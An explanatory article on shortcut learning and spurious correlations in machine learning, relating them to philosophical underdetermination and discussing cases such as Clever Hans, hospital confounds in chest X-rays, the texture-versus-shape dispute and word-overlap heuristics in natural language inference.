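# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations as underdetermination by training data

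## What a shortcut is, and when data cannot rule it out

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained model relies on a shortcut, a rule that does well on the training data and on similar test data but fails where the rule its designers intended would succeed. For example, people mostly photograph cows on grass, so a program that labels animal photographs by detecting grass will label most pictures of cows correctly but fail on a cow standing on a beach. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in the settings that matter. Some shortcuts are learned because the training data fit the shortcut and the intended rule equally well, a condition philosophers of science call underdetermination. This is a popular explanation for shortcut learning, but it is wrong for some shortcuts. Whether it is correct depends on exactly what the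 data contain.

Most of the examples come from supervised learning. Designers collect inputs, such as photographs, and label each with the answer they want. An algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The model ends up with a rule for getting from input to answer, but nobody wrote that rule, and usually nobody can find it by inspecting the model. To check the rule, designers set aside a random part of their examples before training and score the model on those. This is an in-distribution (or "i.i.d.") test. Because the split is random, the test examples resemble the training examples even in ways nobody noticed. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, every cow in the test will too. An out-of-distribution (or "o.o.d.") test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches.

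### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts rules by which of these tests they pass, and illustrates this with a toy problem. A network has to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right.

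The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture has a white pixel, which pictures of moons also have. A smaller set within it contains the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, giving the right output on the training pictures but the wrong one on new pictures of the same kind. A still smaller set also passes the in-distribution test. In the toy problem, it includes at least three rules, which classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The innermost set contains the intended solution, here shape, which still works when somebody moves or resizes the objects. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the in-distribution test but fail after such a change.

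Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, on these pictures. It easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing on pictures in which location no longer went with category. The network had relied on where the stars appeared rather than on shape or the number of white pixels, since either of those would still have worked when only location changed.

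A footnote in the same paper carries much of the argument. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design". The pictures and labels would be the same and the learned rule would differ, so the pictures cannot be what selected location. (The footnote leaves open whether the convolutional network would then go by shape or by pixel count. Its design blocks one shortcut, and the other still fits.)

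Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the toy problem that the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". This is true for the stars and moons, because every training picture fits all three rules. It does not necessarily hold for photographs of cows. The paper describes cows that stand on grassland in *most* of the training data, and a few photographs of cows elsewhere would provide some evidence against using grass to identify cows.

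### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with a shopping example. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That total rules out six oranges, but it doesn't show whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

The classic source for the problem in science is Pierre Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment*, written in the early twentieth century about tests in physics. His main example is Foucault's measurement of the speed of light. Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, the wave theory implied the reverse, and Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Many took this as the end of the projectile theory, but Duhem raised two objections. First, Newton's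 prediction followed from a whole group of assumptions, and the experiment shows that at least one of them is false without showing which. Second, even if only the projectile hypothesis were at fault, the wave hypothesis would not be certain, because a physicist can never be sure of having listed every possible alternative. Duhem points out that Maxwell later offered another, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance. W. V. O. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), extended the problem from physics to all knowledge, treating a person's beliefs as a single web that meets experience only at its edges.

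The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination, which correspond to Duhem's two objections. In holist underdetermination, a prediction has failed and the evidence leaves open which belief to give up. In contrastive underdetermination, more than one theory fits the same body of evidence. Shortcut learning is a contrastive problem because several candidate rules, which are the theories, fit the training set, which is the evidence.

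Philosophers also distinguish permanent from transient underdetermination. Underdetermination is permanent when no observation could ever decide between the rival theories. For example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. In transient cases, the theories do make different predictions, but the evidence that would separate them has not yet come in. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that even apparently permanent underdetermination is provisional, since new instruments and new background assumptions can lead theories that seemed to make the same predictions to make different ones.

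Machine-learning researchers have begun to use the term "underdetermination". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which concerns explanations of how models work inside, takes it from Quine and recommends describing all the solutions that fit the data, then asking what further evidence would distinguish them. This is good advice for shortcuts too, but the analogy has a first limit, which is that such evidence is often easy to get for shortcuts. No test could detect the drift of Newton's universe, whereas a photograph of a cow on sand can help test whether a classifier relies on the background.

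*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot policies that receive a camera view and an instruction in words. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue, task A with cue A and task B with cue B, so a robot can succeed by following the cue and ignoring the instruction. The test swaps the cues, so that a robot told to do task A sees cue B. A robot that follows the instruction will attempt task A, while one that uses the shortcut will attempt task B.

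The new data has to be different, though, because a million more photographs of cows on grass would not break the tie. The underdetermination is usually transient, since other data from the world could resolve it, but it is permanent if examples are always collected the same way. Duhem's remark about unlisted alternatives also applies. A designer who scatters the stars and moons across the picture rules out location as a shortcut, but may never have thought of counting pixels.

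A second, deeper weakness of the analogy is that, on the usual view of science, one of two rival theories is true and the other false, whatever anybody wants. In the stars and moons example, shape and location both describe the training set accurately, and which one is the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) shows this by reversing a familiar example. In a well-known dataset, a model must sort landbirds from waterbirds, and models tend to use the land or water behind the bird. If the designers wanted to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious.

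Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the research literature and found that whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on the purpose. In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but very few of the papers they examined relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not generalise, because a human would not use it, or because using it could do harm. These objections do not always apply together. For example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tide are correlated only because the moon's phase drives both, yet a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. No amount of training data could therefore settle what the designers want. But once they have decided, whether a given rule serves their purpose is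 a factual question that out-of-distribution tests can answer.

### Inductive bias and underspecification

Every dataset underdetermines the rule in a trivial sense. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions likewise fit any fixed training set perfectly. This alone does not explain shortcuts, because it is equally true of models that work. Laudan made a similar complaint about philosophers, saying that they show many responses to the evidence are logically possible and then write as if all of them were equally reasonable.

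When several rules fit the training data, a learner chooses between them through its inductive bias, which is everything apart from fit to the data that makes it prefer one rule over another. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, trace the idea to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. Mitchell argued that some bias is necessary because consistency with the training examples never suffices to pick one generalisation, and a learner that did not go beyond the examples could predict nothing new. Waters and Honenberger add that at least one of the generalisations that fit the examples is wrong about every future case, and a bias towards that one would be no better than having none. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* discusses the philosophical counterpart, the appeal to theoretical virtues such as simplicity and scope to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally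 well.

Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) and the optimisation method. But counting the training data as part of the bias makes it impossible to ask what the bias adds to the data, which is the question here. Mitchell's narrower usage separates the bias from the data, and under it the fully connected network's preference for location is pure inductive bias.

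In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) analyze the whole training procedure, which they call a pipeline, from the choice of model and data to the final in-distribution test. The pipeline selects a predictor *f* from some class *F* to minimize risk, the expected error on fresh examples from the training distribution. Many predictors may have a risk close to the lowest attainable. They call this set *F*\*, and they call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many members of the set. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Underspecification becomes a problem when members of *F*\* behave differently on other distributions, because a pipeline that selects only on in-distribution error has no way to pick the right one. In their experiments, models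 that differed only in details such as the random seed scored alike on the standard test but diverged on tests of other conditions.

Underdetermination is a relation between evidence and hypotheses, while underspecification is a property of a procedure, and either can occur without the other. The star-and-moon pictures fit three rules equally well, yet a network with a strong enough bias towards location would learn the location rule every time. Conversely, because "near-equal" allows small differences, two models with error rates of 1.5% and 2% might both belong to *F*\* even though the data mildly favour one.

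D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failures, where getting the best in-distribution score requires using the spurious feature. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The surgeon may have known things that the image does not show, so the ink carries information about the diagnosis, and a model that ignored it would lose accuracy. But the model is supposed to help with the surgeon's judgement, so it will be used before there is any ink.

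They propose distinguishing structural failure from underspecification by checking whether models trained the same way share the same defect, as they should if the failure is structural, or have defects that vary from run to run, as they should if the pipeline is underspecified. Variation is good evidence of underspecification. Uniform failure is weaker evidence of a structural problem, because a strong inductive bias could lead every run to the same shortcut even when the data fit the shortcut and the intended rule equally well.

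### Three cases in a thousand photographs

Suppose we have 1,000 correctly labeled photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. The animal rule, which is the intended one, labels each photograph by the animal in it. The background rule labels photographs with grass "cow" and those with sand "camel".

Confounding is complete when, for example, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background then both classify every photograph correctly, so the training set cannot distinguish them. An in-distribution test cannot either, because its photographs have the same pattern.

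Suppose the 1,000 photographs include rare counterexamples, with ten cows on sand and ten camels on grass. The background rule now errs on those 20 photographs, or 2%, while the animal rule still errs on none. The data therefore favour the intended rule, but a learner may still adopt the background rule if its inductive bias towards that rule is strong enough to outweigh twenty errors.

A model can again match the intended rule on the training data if it classifies by background and memorises the labels of the twenty exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that very large models are prone to this. The patched rule makes no training errors, but it does make errors on an in-distribution test, where new camels on grass appear at the same 2% rate. Geirhos and colleagues' term for this is overfitting.

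*Structural conflict.* The background again matches the label in 98% of the photographs, but in 50 of them (5%) the animal is unrecognizable because of haze or distance. The labels are still correct, because the photographer knew what was there. The animal rule is no better than chance on those 50 and gets about 25 wrong, for an overall error rate of 2.5%. The background rule has an error rate of 2%, so it beats the intended rule. A rule that uses the animal when it is recognizable and the background when it is not does better than either. If mismatched backgrounds are as common among those 50 photographs as elsewhere, this combined rule gets about one photograph wrong, an overall error rate of about 0.1%.

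| Errors per 1,000 photographs | Animal rule | Background rule | Animal rule with background as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete confounding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare counterexamples | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Structural conflict | about 25 | 20 | about 1 |

Underdetermination in the strict sense occurs only under complete confounding, where the intended rule and the shortcut fit the evidence equally well. Another million photographs from the same source would not change that. With rare counterexamples, the additional photographs would produce about 20,000 more errors for the background rule and none for the animal rule. Under structural conflict, they would only strengthen the case for using the background.

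How much the fallback hurts accuracy depends on the pictures the model is used on. If cows and camels appear on grass and sand at random, the model gets half of the hazy pictures wrong, the same as guessing would. If every background is reversed, it gets all 50 hazy pictures wrong, twice as many as the animal rule, and the pure background rule gets every picture wrong.

Researchers sometimes talk past each other partly because published definitions of a shortcut do not all cover the same cases. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no unified formal definition and list three in use: a feature that works in distribution and fails elsewhere, a feature with a non-causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can overturn. Their own measure compares a model's answers on pairs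 of inputs where two features disagree. Under complete confounding, the training set contains no such pairs, so they would have to come from elsewhere.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label, as grass does when some camels stand on it. This definition covers rare counterexamples but excludes complete confounding. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects to this exclusion, arguing that a spurious correlation can be perfect and that its strength should not affect whether it counts as spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires instead that, in training, the spurious feature carry information about the label that the intended feature lacks, and that in deployment it carry none. This condition describes structural conflict. Under it, grass and sand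 are not spurious features in complete confounding, because the animal already determines the label and the background adds no information.

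## Clever Hans cases and texture bias in image recognition

A "Clever Hans" predictor is a model that gets the right answers from a cue its designers did not intend. The name comes from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who tapped out answers with his hoof when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar, and a commission that examined him in September 1904 found no trickery. In his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how the horse produced his answers.

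### The horse that watched his questioner

People disagreed about whether Hans could think or was reacting to some sign from the people around him. At an ordinary exhibition the questioner knew the answer, so both explanations predicted that Hans would get it right, and more exhibitions of this kind could not have settled the matter. Pfungst therefore ran trials in which nobody present knew the answer, so that the two explanations predicted different results.

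To test reading, Pfungst showed Hans numbers on cards that no human present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to rule out fatigue as the cause of the failures.

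These trials showed that Hans could not calculate, but not what he was using instead. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. To check this, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the twentieth tap, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

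A test like this fails if the cue is still available. In one series on calendar dates, the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who did, was standing by, and Hans got 4 of 14 right. Von Osten's blinders were so small that in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen past them. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it look as though Hans needed no visual sign.

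Hans's training almost completely confounded counting with watching von Osten's head. Hans got bread or carrots for correct answers, and either strategy earned the reward as long as von Osten knew the answer and moved his head on time. But even von Osten got correct responses only about 90% of the time, and when he mistimed the movement, Hans missed a reward that counting would have earned. Still, a horse is presumably much more inclined to learn to respond to a head movement than to learn arithmetic.

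### Source tags, hospitals and silence

A century later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found something similar in a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older method that works from statistics of a picture's local features, and it did well on the in-distribution test for horses. The researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score for "horse" back step by step to the pixels, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. A heatmap of the shares shows which parts of the picture contributed most. For some horse pictures, that was the lower left corner, where a small line of text, called a source tag, credited the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

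A heatmap only suggests a hypothesis, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it much as Pfungst had, by removing the cue and then supplying it. Cutting out the tag made the model much less likely to answer "horse". Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The tag alone would be a poor rule, since it misses four fifths of the horses. The rule that competes with the intended one is "a horse or a tag", and only a tagged picture without a horse could distinguish them. Such pictures were evidently rare or absent, so the two rules were completely or almost completely confounded. Training on these photographs did not always produce the shortcut, though. A deep neural network fine-tuned on them barely reacted when the tag was removed. It had already trained on other images, so the extra data, and not only its inductive bias, may explain the difference.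 That network had a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that made each picture square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only when software sorted the heatmaps into groups.

The horse tags are a better example than the more popular story of a military network that supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of spotting tanks. That story is poorly documented.

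Hospitals also leave marks on their images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept X-rays from Indiana for an out-of-distribution test. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone gives 0.861.

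The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, because identifying the hospital doesn't help when every image comes from the same one. In Indiana it scored 0.815, higher than the networks trained on one source (0.725 and 0.756), although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap. Training on both sources may not have harmed the network, but it made the in-distribution score misleading.

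A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray helped reveal the source, but covering it would not have been enough, because most regions of a typical NIH image were sufficient to identify the source. This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those sources and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

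This is structural conflict, because the hospital provided information about the label that the network could not get from the lungs. Ignoring the hospital would therefore have lowered the network's in-distribution score. Part of the reason is that the labelling software for Mount Sinai used a looser standard than the other two sources. It counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so identical lungs could get different labels depending on the source.

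Shortcuts can also arise before anyone supplies labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines models that learn without task labels, including some that turn each image into a list of numbers that other developers can use to build classifiers. A COVID-19 classifier built on one of these models, PubMedCLIP, had an accuracy of 88.6% averaged over the two classes, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from the only collection that contained both positive and negative ones. PubMedCLIP rated COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of text printed on them. The negative X-rays from that collection were counterexamples to any rule based on its markings, but PubMedCLIP's representation made them hard for the classifier to use.

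Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning method more than the data. Their clearest evidence comes from factory inspection, where a simple model flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much, pixel by pixel, from the nearest photographs of good products. When they switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, the model's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The model had been relying partly on irrelevant fine detail that the new method smoothed away. With the same photographs, adding up absolute pixel differences instead of squared ones made the drop larger, and using fourth powers made it smaller. The training set contains only good products, so nothing in it shows which differences are defects, and the distance formula determines how much each difference counts.

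Other cases are harder to classify. An earlier team had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silence in one collection of clinical speech, so Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, audited five others. They trained classifiers on full recordings, on the first second, and on silence alone. For dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, classifiers using one set of features scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings. On a Parkinson's collection recorded by smartphone, the same features gave only 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings. For depression, both scores were 0.74, but always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66 because about three quarters of the participants were not depressed. The stuttering collection has no fluent speakers, so its score of 0.89 on silence measures how well a classifier identified the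 recording site.

Jouaiti and Ma's claim that silence often matched or beat full recordings "across all datasets" is too strong. The dysarthria result is striking, but that dataset has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them includes about three people. Silence may also include breathing, which dysarthria affects. The confounding is incomplete, since silence predicts the diagnosis imperfectly. This could be structural conflict if silence adds information that speech lacks, but the audit did not compare speech alone with speech plus silence.

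### Texture and shape

Tags and hospital tokens are accidents of how people collected the data. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, but a network that goes by skin alone will fail on a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures of this kind. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images with the shape of one category and the texture of another. Four convolutional networks that had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, then classified them. Human observers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. (The study had 97 observers across all nine of its experiments.)

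Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, humans chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that classifying ImageNet pictures requires little information about shape. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process only small patches of an image and cannot use how distant patches fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions include the correct category for 86.4% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the figure is still 70.0%.

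Local features are therefore nearly enough, and the data only weakly favour global shape. This resembles the case of rare counterexamples, but here they are not very rare, since the BagNet's error rate of 13.6% is almost twice the ordinary network's 7.1%. The architecture also allows a network to use shape, since the same ResNet-50 chose shape 81% of the time after training on pictures with scrambled textures.

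### The dispute over the conflicting images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that the style-transfer images do not isolate texture. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the surface pattern. It also spreads the pattern over the background, so the texture category fills more of the picture than the shape category does. The human observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

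Their alternative is to damage one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They reduce texture with a filter that blurs surfaces but mostly keeps edges. They disrupt global shape by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and a 6-by-6 grid disrupts local shape as well. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the damaged pictures.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
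|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% |
| ConvNeXt | 91% | 94% | 61% |
| Swin transformer | 91% | 92% | 71% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

If the standard ResNet-50 relied mainly on texture, the filter should have impaired it more than the shuffling. But the shuffling was the more severe kind of damage. Burgert and colleagues measured that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges, which may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. It is safer to compare humans with networks on the same damaged pictures, and in that comparison the standard ResNet-50 depends much more on intact local shape than humans do.

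Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods. People they asked to name the shape and the texture in the original conflicting images were right 78% of the time for shape but only 42% for texture. They also object to the ratio score, because a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They argue that Burgert and colleagues' method does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on relative scores. The method also failed to show the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training should have encouraged it.

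Kim and colleagues instead test shape and texture in separate images and score how highly a model ranks the right category among all the categories it knows. On this test, the texture share for ResNet-50 is 0.49, which is essentially no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But they validated the test partly by checking that its results matched their expectations about each training method, and they chose 20 categories with especially distinctive shapes or textures. On less distinctive categories, most of the expected differences were no longer statistically significant.

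Part of the original claim still holds. People and ImageNet-trained convolutional networks classify the conflicting images differently, and local features are enough to classify most of ImageNet, although a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye as well as fur. But the idea that ResNet-50 recognises ordinary photographs mainly by texture, in the narrow sense of repeating surface patterns, has not held up. Neither has the stronger idea that convolutional networks are *inherently* biased towards texture, although Geirhos and colleagues' own retraining result was already evidence against it.

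A modern training recipe brings ResNet-50 much closer to humans, and the CLIP transformer, which learned from images paired with text, matches them when local shape is disrupted. However, EfficientNet, another recent architecture, is even more fragile than the standard ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of transformers trained on very large collections, and found that every version they tested preferred shape. Training data also affect which features a model uses. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on aerial and satellite images, it relied much more on texture, and on several medical collections it relied heavily on colour.

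### When the test underdetermines the rule

Behavioural tests can also fail to determine which rule a model has learned. If ResNet-50 calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant, it may prefer texture, it may be using bits of elephant outline that style transfer copied along with the skin, or it may be adding up evidence over the whole picture, most of which is elephant skin. The cat may also be too hard to make out. All four explanations predict the same answer, so testing more networks on the same 1,280 images would not separate them, just as more exhibitions would not have shown whether Hans could count.

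Duhem's point that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions applies here too. The prediction that a network using shape will answer "cat" also assumes, for example, that style transfer leaves the cat recognisable and adds only texture.

The source tag's influence was easier to test because an experimenter can remove the tag without changing the horse. Texture is present throughout the image, and both Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate it from shape. The results of any texture bias test therefore depend partly on the method used to isolate texture.

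## Word-overlap rules in language inference, and what decides between rules that fit

Experimenters cannot fully separate texture from shape, but they can reorder a sentence's words without changing them, which makes it easier to test for shortcuts in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise.

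### Three heuristics and the examples against them

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three heuristics that a model might use to decide when to answer "entailment". They counted the examples that support and contradict each heuristic in the MNLI training set, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs that crowd workers helped to write.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" when the hypothesis | Pair it gets wrong | Examples for | Examples against |
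|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

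The constituent cases are also subsequence cases, and all of those are also lexical overlap cases, so the counts overlap.

The training set contains a few counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, so the confounding is incomplete. The heuristic is wrong for 11% of the pairs it applies to, but those 261 pairs are only 0.07% of the training set. Errors on these pairs would barely lower accuracy on an in-distribution test. If such pairs are equally common in MNLI's development set of 9,815 pairs, it contains only six or seven.

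Even these counterexamples may be only weak evidence against the overlap heuristic. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can keep the overlap heuristic and also answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. Duhem described this kind of move, in which someone saves a hypothesis from a failed prediction by changing something else. Adding the negation heuristic also works better than memorising the exceptions, because it gets new pairs of the same kind right. It does not cover the other 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

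The three heuristics, as strictly defined, apply to under 1% of MNLI, so a model that does well on it must have learned much more. It may have learned a looser version of them, in which entailment is more likely when the two sentences share more words. If so, these counts cover only part of the evidence for and against using overlap.

### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models use the heuristics. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and they generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that all the sentences were plausible and a model couldn't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" without considering the premise. HANS combines "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment",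 so guessing scores 50%.

They trained four models on MNLI and then tested them. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. BERT had already learned from a large amount of unlabeled text. All four scored at least 93% in each category where the heuristics give the right answer. The table shows their accuracy on MNLI and in the categories where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

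| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". For sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", it correctly labeled the first clause, "the senators ran", as not entailed half the time, but it never did so for the second clause, "the professors recommended the doctor".

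Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. HANS is therefore harder for people than MNLI, on which crowd workers in another study scored 92%. But the crowd workers tested on HANS did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so they were probably not using the heuristics.

HANS does not fully identify the rule a model has learned. For example, ESIM's scores are consistent with the model using either three separate heuristics or only the lexical overlap heuristic, which covers all three kinds of case.

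### One hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but on subject-object swaps they scored between 0% and 66.2%, with an average of 19%.

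This is underspecification, but accuracy varied this much in only one of the six main HANS categories. It ranged from 5% to 55% where lexical overlap misleads, compared with 1% to 14% where the subsequence heuristic misleads and 3% to 24% where the constituent heuristic does. Where the heuristics are right, accuracy was always at least 93%. Some of what BERT learns from MNLI therefore depends on chance, and the rest seems to depend on a bias common to all the runs. For instance, no run scored above 4% on misleading passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail "The senators helped the managers".

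The category averages hide some variation. In the constituent category, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% on clauses that follow words like "unless" but never exceeded 3% on some other constructions.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the ten models that did best on the misleading overlap cases with the ten that did worst. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tested the combination on MNLI. Accuracy hardly fell when the join came early. When it came after about three quarters of the layers, accuracy fell sharply if one model was from the best ten and the other from the worst ten, but hardly at all if both were from the same ten. The two groups therefore process even ordinary MNLI sentences differently in their final layers, although their MNLI scores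 are almost the same.

D'Amour and colleagues also varied BERT's pretraining, fine-tuning 20 models from each of five pretraining runs. Accuracy on HANS again varied, and its rank correlation with accuracy on MNLI was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would not help find one that avoids the heuristics.

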